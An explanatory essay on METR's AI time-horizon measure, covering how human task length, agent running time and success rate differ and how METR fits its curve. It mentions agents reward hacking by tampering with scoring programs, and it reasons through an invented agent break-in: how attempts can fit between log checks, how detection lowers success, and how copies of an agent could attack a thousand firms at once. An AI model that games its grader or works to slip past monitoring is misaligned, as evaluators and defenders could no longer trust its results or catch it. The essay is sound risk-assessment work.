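# Human task length, running time and success rate in judging how dangerous an AI agent could be

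## Task length, running time and success rate

An AI agent is an AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has access to tools and runs in a loop. On each turn, the model reads its instructions and the state of the computer it is working on, then chooses and takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. It checks the result and repeats the process until it finishes or reaches a limit. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that agents took about 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks in use in September 2025, with a good deal of reasoning before each.

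METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It is best known for a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length here means the working time a skilled human needs to complete the task. METR makes this prediction by fitting a curve to the agent's results on a large set of tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart of these horizons as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers.

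According to the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR proposes to extend the trend in its chart forward to get advance warning of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research and to do catastrophic harm. The underlying worry is dangerous autonomy, which is an AI system's ability to carry out actions that cause very large harm without human help. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it considered three routes to catastrophe: the AI improves itself, copies itself onto machines that its developer does not control ("rogue replication"), or sabotages an AI laboratory. METR judged all three unlikely for that model.

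### One task and its three numbers

Suppose a company tests its defences by giving a security professional an ordinary employee's account and asking her to use it to get into a locked file server. She needs eight hours. An AI agent with the same account and instructions works for 25 minutes per attempt and, over many attempts, succeeds in half of them.

Each of those tries is an attempt, one complete run at the task from a fresh start. The eight hours are the task length. The 25 minutes are the running time, the clock time the agent takes. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task, here one half. If the agent did about as well on other tasks of this length, its 50 percent time horizon would be roughly eight hours. These figures are invented, and the gap between human and agent is fairly wide. The agent here is about 19 times as fast as the professional,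 whereas agents are "typically several times faster" on tasks they complete, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Task length indicates roughly how hard a job an AI agent can manage, measured by the labour a human attacker would need to do it. It doesn't measure the agent's speed, and it reveals less about skill than one might expect. Filan illustrated the problem to Rein with two examples. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes for anyone who can do it, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for anyone who knows how, though far fewer people do. Task length treats the two as equal. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise because other benchmarks already test whether models can answer questions that few people can. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but it is a drawback when judging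 danger, because a step that a rare specialist finishes in ten minutes counts as a ten-minute task, however few such specialists there are.

The running time affects how long the company has to notice. It also limits this agent to 57 attempts a day if it makes them one after another. It doesn't indicate how difficult a task is, since an agent can spend 25 minutes on something as simple as renaming files. METR declines to publish running times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and with the provider whose computers run the model.

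The success rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It doesn't include what an attempt costs or what happens after a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time might fail quietly and leave the account as it found it, or it might trip an alarm in the first minute. These failures put the company in very different positions.

### Three misreadings

**A five-hour time horizon means that an AI can replace five hours of serial human labour with a 50 percent success rate, not that it runs alone for five hours.** Thomas Kwa, a main author of the paper that introduced the measure, makes this point at the start of a note on its limitations that METR (2026) published in January. He adds that AIs that solve a task are usually much faster than humans. METR also states in its list of questions that the horizon is not the length of time that current agents can act autonomously.

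Several publications confuse human task length with an AI's running time. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, said the chart shows "how long you can reasonably expect an AI system to keep working". Another Banyan Hill edition said AI was "doubling the amount of time it can stay on task" about every seven months. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book, introduces the measure with the phrase "Working independently for five hours" and calls that a workday minus lunch. The Faster, Please! commentary *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* conflates the two times by saying that METR tests how long systems can autonomously handle tasks that take skilled humans considerable time.

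A few examples cannot show how common the error is, and some writers avoid it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the chart ranks models by the complexity of the tasks they complete, measured by how long a human programmer takes. Still, METR thought the question common enough to answer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted the original plot.

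Horizons are mistaken for running times partly because real running times are reported in the same units. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim of late 2025 about running time, which was that its model Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app. METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to the chart in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Both can be right, because an agent can keep going for 30 hours on one project and still fail half the time at unrelated tasks that take a person five hours. Reading both figures as running times would wrongly suggest that Anthropic or METR had made a large error.

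**People cannot hand over every task under five hours to an agent with a five-hour horizon.** The plainest reason is that the horizon marks a success rate of only 50 percent. Kwa notes that some tasks, where errors are damaging and hard to spot, need a success rate of 98 percent or more before automation is worthwhile. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent rate therefore partly reflects a mix of tasks the agent reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails, and the person delegating may not know which kind hers is.

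An agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require an agent to read and operate a screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, in part because the models are poor at interpreting images. Kwa estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Success rates vary widely even within one AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents have a success rate of 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

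METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion of success that a computer can check. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which tried less clearly defined work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

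This unevenness offers little reassurance. Rein said METR concentrates on software and security partly because the dangers it worries about most depend on those skills. A harmful plan that requires physical work may stall at a step a person finishes in minutes, but one carried out entirely on computers relies on the skills agents are best at.

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts is also a short task repeated many times, since many people, or many copies of a model, could each take a share. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers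 what they have already tried. The word "serial" in Kwa's definition expresses this condition.

The rule has a worrying implication when the work is harmful. Suppose that the agent from the invented example targets a thousand companies instead of one, all with similar servers. A human professional would need 8,000 hours, about four years at the 167 working hours a month that METR uses. By METR's rule this is still an eight-hour task, within reach of an agent with an eight-hour horizon. With enough computers, a thousand copies could make their attempts in the same 25 minutes, and if the success rate held from company to company, about 500 of them would get in. An eight-hour horizon therefore roughly limits how much connected work the agent can get right in one piece, but it doesn't limit the total work the agent can do to eight hours.

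Some harms can't be divided into separate tasks like this. If the agent had to break into one company to get the knowledge it needed to break into the next, and so on, the relevant task length would be that of the whole chain, and an eight-hour horizon would give little reason to expect the agent to finish.

### Why the confusion matters for catastrophe

Mistaking task length for running time makes people think they have longer to react than they do. If the company's security team hears that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, it might check the logs every four hours, expecting to catch any break-in about halfway through. But the agent could make nine complete attempts, one after another, between two checks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks whether the agents inside an AI company could cause serious harm without being caught. To answer that, an assessor needs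 to know how fast the agents work and how fast the people and programs watching them work, and the horizon measures neither.

The error may not always go in this direction. METR's remark about speed concerns tasks that agents complete, and a 30-hour run leaves plenty of time to intervene if somebody is watching. But agents are usually faster than people, so a defender who plans around how long a person would take is likely to have less time than expected.

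It is a mistake to dismiss the 50 percent success rate when judging how dangerous an agent could be. After METR published its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph which demands only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance". He is right about that, and it may settle the matter for an employer who wants to hand over the payroll. But an intruder needs only one success before somebody stops her. She can tell at once whether the file server has opened, so she can discard failed attempts and try again. With a 50 percent chance each time, two attempts give her a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

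An agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent success fails about half of its eight-hour tasks, so it is also a mistake to assume that it can reliably do them. A failure can be terminal, meaning that it rules out further attempts because somebody detects it or nobody can undo it. If the company's alarm goes off at the first wrong move and the security team closes the account, the agent has only one attempt, and its chance of getting in is one half however fast it works. A plan with three such steps, each of which has to work the first time, would succeed about once in eight tries.

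METR's tasks give little information about how an agent would perform against an alert opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own paper as saying that very few of the tasks are "punishing", so an agent can usually make a mistake and carry on. METR's paper lists this as a difference from real work. A published horizon could therefore overstate what an agent would achieve against such an opponent, and the chart doesn't show by how much.

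In the invented break-in, comparing the task length with the agent's horizon gives a rough idea of whether the agent is capable of reaching the server. The running time and the interval between inspections determine how many attempts the agent can make before anyone looks. The number it is likely to need depends on its success rate, and whether it gets another attempt after a failure depends on how the company responds. An intruder who can pay for a hundred attempts is also more dangerous than one who can pay for only one with the same agent. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed measures of agent ability, comparing how agents' performance changes with spending. A longer horizon, a faster agent, a higher success rate and a cheaper attempt would each make the break-in more likely, though hardly by the same amount.

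## How METR measures the time horizon

METR calculates the time horizon from how long skilled people need for each task and how often the agent completes it. The calculation does not use the agent's running time.

### Timing the humans

METR's original suite, from March 2025, has 170 tasks. Witkin counts 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, whose tasks take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. In January METR (2026) released a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. The easiest tasks require a fact that anyone could look up, while harder ones require a working piece of software or a trained machine-learning model. Each task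 comes with written instructions, a place to put the answer and a program that scores it.

METR measures a task's length by paying people to do it and timing them. These "baseliners" have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

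METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of their product, where n is the number of successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. A few people tend to take far longer than the rest, and the geometric mean gives their times less influence. Kwa says in METR's January note on the measure's limitations that the ordinary average would make the times about 25 percent longer.

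Many baseliners fail. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 61 percent of human attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded, and only 110 of the 189 tasks had even one success. For the others, the task's creator or someone else who knew the task estimated a time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's public data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29 percent of the tasks in the 228-task suite have an expert's estimate. Measured human times are much rarer among long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR has them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

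Cost is a large part of the reason. A baseliner paid $100 an hour would earn $4,000, before bonuses, for one attempt at a 40-hour task. If people succeeded at such tasks as often as they did across HCAST, timing three successes would take about five attempts and cost about $20,000 per task.

The resulting times may be too long or too short. Dropping the failures shortens them, because some of the people who gave up would have needed the longest. Kwa defends the choice by saying that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons, though he accepts that counting a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would lengthen the estimates. But baseliners are new to each task, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in their usual job.

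Witkin believes that the human times are too poor to support the chart at all. He calculates that the original study had about three successful completions per task, by people METR's staff found mainly through their professional networks. METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. If they did work slowly, both the task lengths and the horizons are too long.

The bonuses that Witkin describes weaken the point that hourly pay rewarded slow work. The fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to the full hourly rate times the average time everyone took. If a task took four hours on average, someone on $100 an hour would gain $400 by being fastest and $100 by dawdling for an hour, so only people who didn't expect to win had a reason to dawdle.

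His point about numbers is stronger, since three people can't establish how long a task takes. Kwa replies that METR's main result doesn't need them to. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, and the results barely changed when METR added random errors to the human times. This is a good defence of the trend, but it gives less support to any particular horizon. If every human time were double the true figure, every horizon would be doubled too, and the growth rate would look the same. Since horizons double about every four months, AI agents would then reach a dangerous level of ability about four months later than the chart suggests. Errors confined to the long tasks could matter more, because they could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

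### Running the agent

METR first connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times independently on each task in the main set. Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The runs of one task often all succeed or all fail, so six of them are less informative than runs of six different tasks would be.

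Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. When an agent cheats often, these scoring decisions can affect the estimated time horizon more than anything else in the calculation.

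Suppose an agent solves a third of its four-hour tasks honestly, cheats on a third and fails the rest. Its success rate is 33 percent if METR counts the cheating as failure, 50 percent if it discards those runs, and 67 percent if it counts them as successes. With the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, described below, the horizons would be about 73 minutes, four hours and 13 hours. None of these is simply correct for judging danger, because an agent that cheated on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, and finding a hole in a scoring program is itself a skill that an intruder would use.

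Some models may also have seen the answers. Witkin notes that about 34 percent of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are very likely in the training data. Of the 35 task families he could match to the original time-horizon study, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. An agent that remembers a solution gets the same score as one that works it out. There won't be a published solution for breaking into a company's private network, although weaknesses in the software it uses may have been published.

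### The curve and its two ends

METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for each task. It fits a logistic curve, which falls in a smooth S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve runs along the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to 20. It can be written as

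S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where S(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the 50 percent horizon in minutes, and b is the slope. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half. A larger b means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.

With slope b, each doubling of task length shrinks the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of 2^b. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve as a straight line, ln(S/(1 − S)) = α − β log₂(t), so h = 2^(α/β) and b = β/ln 2. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the results, giving less weight to each task in a large family so that a batch of similar tasks doesn't dominate.

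Claude Opus 4.5 provides a worked example. On the original suite its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, at 50 percent success and only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Setting S(27) to 0.8 gives (27/289)^b = 0.25, so b is ln(0.25)/ln(27/289), or about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore divides this model's odds of success by about 1.5. The rest of the curve follows from those two numbers:

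| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 10% | about 200 hours |
| 1% | about 12,500 hours |

The last row amounts to more than six years of full-time work, but METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Every figure below the 50 percent row therefore comes from extending the curve past the data.

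The upper rows are also doubtful, because the curve has only two parameters and METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. Kwa points out that when a model improves on very hard tasks, the extra successes flatten the whole curve, including the part for easy tasks, which can lower the model's 80 percent horizon. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent while its 80 percent horizon, as The Decoder observes, was about the same as that of older models.

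The logistic curve is also a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, and also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. But such curves can differ greatly away from the 50 percent point. An exponential curve through Opus 4.5's 50 percent point would put its 95 percent horizon at 21 minutes instead of two, and its 10 percent horizon at 16 hours instead of about 200. An exponential curve might fit METR's data worse because its slope can't be adjusted separately, but the gap shows how much the table's figures depend on the formula.

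Errors in the human times can also change the slope. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's published individual runs, works out the effect. The fitted curve is too flat if the recorded times scatter at random around the true ones, but the slope is unaffected if the true times scatter around an assigned value. In the paper's toy calculations, random errors in the recorded times inflated its measure of flatness by 5.8 and 10.9 percent. Correcting Opus 4.5's curve by the larger amount would raise the 80 percent horizon from 27 minutes to about 34 and cut the 10 percent horizon from about 200 hours to about 140. These changes are modest compared with the effect of choosing a different shape for the curve.

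Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. So many are probably needed because rare failures seldom turn up in small samples. Even over 300 tasks, an agent that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of never failing. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be sound. If 2 percent were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. Timing humans on 300 tasks of 40 hours each would cost $6 million, at $20,000 per task.

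METR's curve is less well supported at very low and very high success rates than in between, which is a serious gap for anyone assessing danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times can make use of tasks the agent completes only one time in ten or one time in a hundred, while an attacker who gets a single chance needs tasks it completes nearly every time.

### Horizons in 2026

As models improved, the middle of the curve became uncertain as well. METR calculates its confidence intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each. For Opus 4.5 the interval ran from under two hours to over 20, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours and, as Lee reports, an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite,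 so METR had few failures to help it set an upper limit. Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a mistake in its regularisation, a standard technique that keeps fitted values from becoming too extreme. The correction cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

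Kinniment and colleagues presented the replacement suite in November. Newsroom America says it includes more open-ended tasks and others "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. These times are estimates, and few of the old suite's long tasks had measured times either. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, so the work week is best treated as a rough figure. It agrees with Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Naam reproduces and disputes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, based his estimate on Anthropic's internal index of model ability instead of new tests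 on tasks.

A doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply horizons by ten in a year. In its original paper, METR found that horizons doubled every six or seven months over the long run. It extended that trend and expected AIs to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the newer rate of 3.6 months per doubling.

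I would be wrong to treat that as a forecast of when an agent could carry out a month-long attack.

 

Kwa warns that reasonable people could extend the trend quite differently, because METR's tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length involve working with others.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Expressing ability in human hours makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the same results.

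The straight line was nearly right over most of the range, but the curve was almost flat between about two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures.

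The correction mostly affects older AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. It gives little reason to doubt the 50 percent horizons of newer models. There is more reason to doubt their 80 percent horizons, since Opus 4.5's 27 minutes lies at the edge of the flat band, where a small change in ability can change the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason for the line to stay straight for tasks longer than those in the suite, so a future jump in the horizon from a week to a month could be easy or very hard.

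Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the two correlated only weakly on tasks about understanding video, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically relevant work. Kwa mentions that even for software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance jobs and a model's success at them, although price should reflect the hours involved. He doesn't know why. METR's horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a screen by sight, which would reduce a horizon like Opus 4.5's to between three and seven minutes, though an intruder who can work by typed commands may never need that skill.

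Naam argues that the chart overstates ability even within AI research. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents, he finds 80 percent success on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI result includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He also uses a general index of AI ability to project horizons on METR's scale, and these are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

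Part of the gap comes from how each side counts human time. METR times newcomers, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times, which messy work could plausibly explain. Messiness matters more for some harmful tasks than for others. Sabotaging a research programme might involve the kind of work that agents at OpenAI do badly, whereas opening a locked server has a clear result that an agent can check.

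### Few tasks punish a mistake

The suite's most important limitation for judging harm is that a single mistake causes failure in few of its tasks. METR's paper, as Witkin quotes it, gives cost as part of the reason. If one mistake ended a task, more baseliners would fail, and METR would pay for their hours without getting a usable completion time.

The paper lists other differences from real work that support the same conclusion. The tasks involve no other agents to compete or cooperate with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment generally changes only when the agent changes it. A company under attack differs in all these ways, since its staff can read the logs, change passwords and disconnect machines while the intruder is working. METR also scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors to capture such differences. No model in the original study succeeded more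 than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that the headline horizons depended on tidy conditions.

In the earlier break-in example, the agent succeeds in half its attempts when mistakes have no consequences. Suppose it makes three mistakes in a typical successful attempt, such as trying a wrong password, and each has a one in ten chance of alerting the security team. It then gets through all three unnoticed 73 percent of the time, so its success rate falls from 50 to 36 percent. If each mistake has a three in ten chance of raising the alarm, the rate falls to 17 percent. On a curve with Opus 4.5's slope, success rates of 36 and 17 percent on an eight-hour task correspond to horizons of about three hours and half an hour.

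The human time would also change, because a professional who had to avoid detection would work more slowly and check each step. The same break-in might take her 20 hours instead of eight. The longer human time would partly offset the agent's lower success rate when METR calculated the horizon, but nobody could tell by how much without timing people under those conditions.

Real attackers also have an advantage over METR's agents because they can look for a company with poor defences. If the target keeps no logs, most mistakes have no consequences for the attacker, and the published horizon may be a fair guide.

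## What repeated attempts add to a 50 percent success rate

An intruder who picks a company that keeps no logs can retry as many times as her resources allow. The usefulness of a 50 percent success rate to her therefore depends on how much each further attempt improves her chances. METR's data, in which each agent tries each task several times, suggest that her chances improve much more slowly than in the textbook calculation, where they rise very quickly.

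### The calculation for independent attempts

Call the probability that one attempt succeeds p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, five attempts all fail only one time in 32, so its chance of at least one success (pass@5) is 96.9 percent. At a 5 percent success rate, 45 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. When the success rate p is small, reaching 90 percent takes roughly 2.3/p attempts, so an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries needs about 230.

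Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, it equals p^k, which is about 3 percent for five attempts at 50 percent. Pass@k is the relevant measure for an intruder, who needs only one success, while pass^k matters to an employer who needs payroll to run correctly every time. Researchers at Princeton found a substantial gap between the two measures in every model they tested.

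Both formulas assume that p is the same on every task, but an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models repeated attempts at 396 tasks and found systematic departures from p^k. They also cite an older test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 percent of a set of retail tasks on a single try. If its chance had been 61 percent on every task, it would have completed about 2 percent of them eight times out of eight, but it completed 25 percent. The model must have been nearly certain to complete some of the tasks and much less likely than 61 percent to complete others.

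### Failures cluster on particular tasks

The same thing happens in METR's data, where the tasks near GPT-5's horizon split roughly into a third it always completed, a third it always failed and a third with mixed results. If GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance of completing each mixed task on any one attempt, then with five attempts per task it would complete all of the first third and 96.9 percent of the mixed third at least once, or 66 percent of all the tasks. More attempts can't raise the figure above 67 percent, because GPT-5 fails the remaining tasks every time.

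| Attempts | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, GPT-5 pattern | All succeed, if independent | All succeed, GPT-5 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% | 3% | 34% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 0.1% | 33% |

The 67 percent ceiling may not be a real limit, because six runs can't distinguish a task that is impossible for the agent from one that is merely very hard. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt will fail all six of METR's runs 74 percent of the time. If the agent had that chance on every task in the failing third, it would succeed on 73 percent of the tasks with five attempts and 97 percent with 45. The GPT-5 pattern is therefore good evidence about what an intruder could do with five attempts, but poor evidence about what one could do with fifty.

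Other AIs' results cluster by task, as GPT-5's do. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an AI's runs at a task in METR's data all succeeded or all failed, and found that 83 percent of the sets of runs did. If METR's curve gave the right probability for each task and the runs were independent, about 60 percent would. Even that expected figure is high because many of the tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. Two tasks that take a person equally long can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

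Runs could also agree because METR launched them together and they hit the same broken server. Ruiqi Zhao tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* by comparing runs from the same batch with runs from different batches. Runs in the same batch didn't agree noticeably more often, but the test is weak. In simulations, it detected a modest batch effect at most 13 percent of the time.

*FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a small example of the same kind in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in one run and six in another. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, including four that it solved both times. If it had been equally likely to solve each of the 48, it would have solved about 11 different problems on average, with fewer than one solved both times.

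Clustering helps anyone who needs repeated successes. Zhao quotes an analysis of METR's runs by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this "pass^4 horizon" was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the larger set. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would therefore have a 50 percent chance of four straight successes on tasks of a little under three and a half hours.

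If success depended only on task length and luck, the drop would be much larger. To have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row, an agent needs an 84 percent chance on each attempt. On a curve of METR's form with a slope of 1, it reaches 84 percent on tasks about five times shorter than its horizon. With the flatter slope worked out earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, the tasks have to be 17 times shorter. The agent with an eight-hour horizon would have an even chance of four straight successes only on tasks of 90 minutes with the first slope, or half an hour with the second.

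This changes the odds for a plan that fails if any step fails. If the plan repeats a step with a 50 percent success rate three times, and GPT-5's pattern applies, all three attempts succeed 38 percent of the time, rather than the 12.5 percent expected if they were independent. An agent that has opened one server of a certain kind will probably open the next, and one that has failed several times on that kind of server will probably keep failing.

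### How failure builds up during a task

The reason agents fail more often on longer tasks is disputed. They may make occasional slips, which are more likely to occur somewhere in a longer task. In that case, a second attempt has an independent chance of succeeding. Or long tasks may more often include something the agent can't do, in which case a second attempt will fail at the same point.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued for a very simple version of the first view, in which an agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of human working time if it hasn't failed so far. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, which is equal to its 50 percent horizon. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with an eight-hour half-life succeeds at 16-hour tasks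 25 percent of the time and at four-hour tasks 71 percent of the time.

Ord thought the likely mechanism was a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time succeeds less often at two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting each day right, it has a 25 percent chance of getting both right. This mechanism would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

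The model predicts that the 50 percent horizon should be about three times as long as the 80 percent one and about seventy times as long as the 99 percent one, which METR's data can test. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 50 percent horizons four to six times as long as the 80 percent ones. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven. Ord compared his prediction with one AI system, for which the ratio was four, and reasonably attributed the difference to noise, but a ratio of nearly eleven is harder to explain that way.

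People don't fit the constant-hazard model either. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50 percent at an hour and a half. The model would lower it to 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same effect.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task. The task's length determines its rating, and the difference between the two ratings determines the odds that the agent succeeds. This leads to METR's curve with a slope of 1. Under this model, a 16-hour task is a stronger opponent than an eight-hour one, but it doesn't have to be a sequence of shorter tasks.

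By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number for how the hazard changes during a task. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a falling one. The fitted value was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment as it gets further into a task.

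The Weibull curve is another reason to doubt estimates of horizons at high success rates. Ord notes that its 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and that the data don't show which curve is right. For Opus 4.5, that would mean a horizon of a third of a second instead of seven seconds.

Zhao proved in November 2026 that a horizon curve can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the others. It completes 73 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of eight-hour tasks. If the hazard were also the same across tasks, 73 percent at one hour would imply only 8 percent at eight hours. The hazard seems to fall during a task because almost all of the successes at eight hours come from the tasks with the 16-hour half-life.

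Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao goes further, showing that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard. A suitable mix of tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard rises on every task, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish between the two cases.

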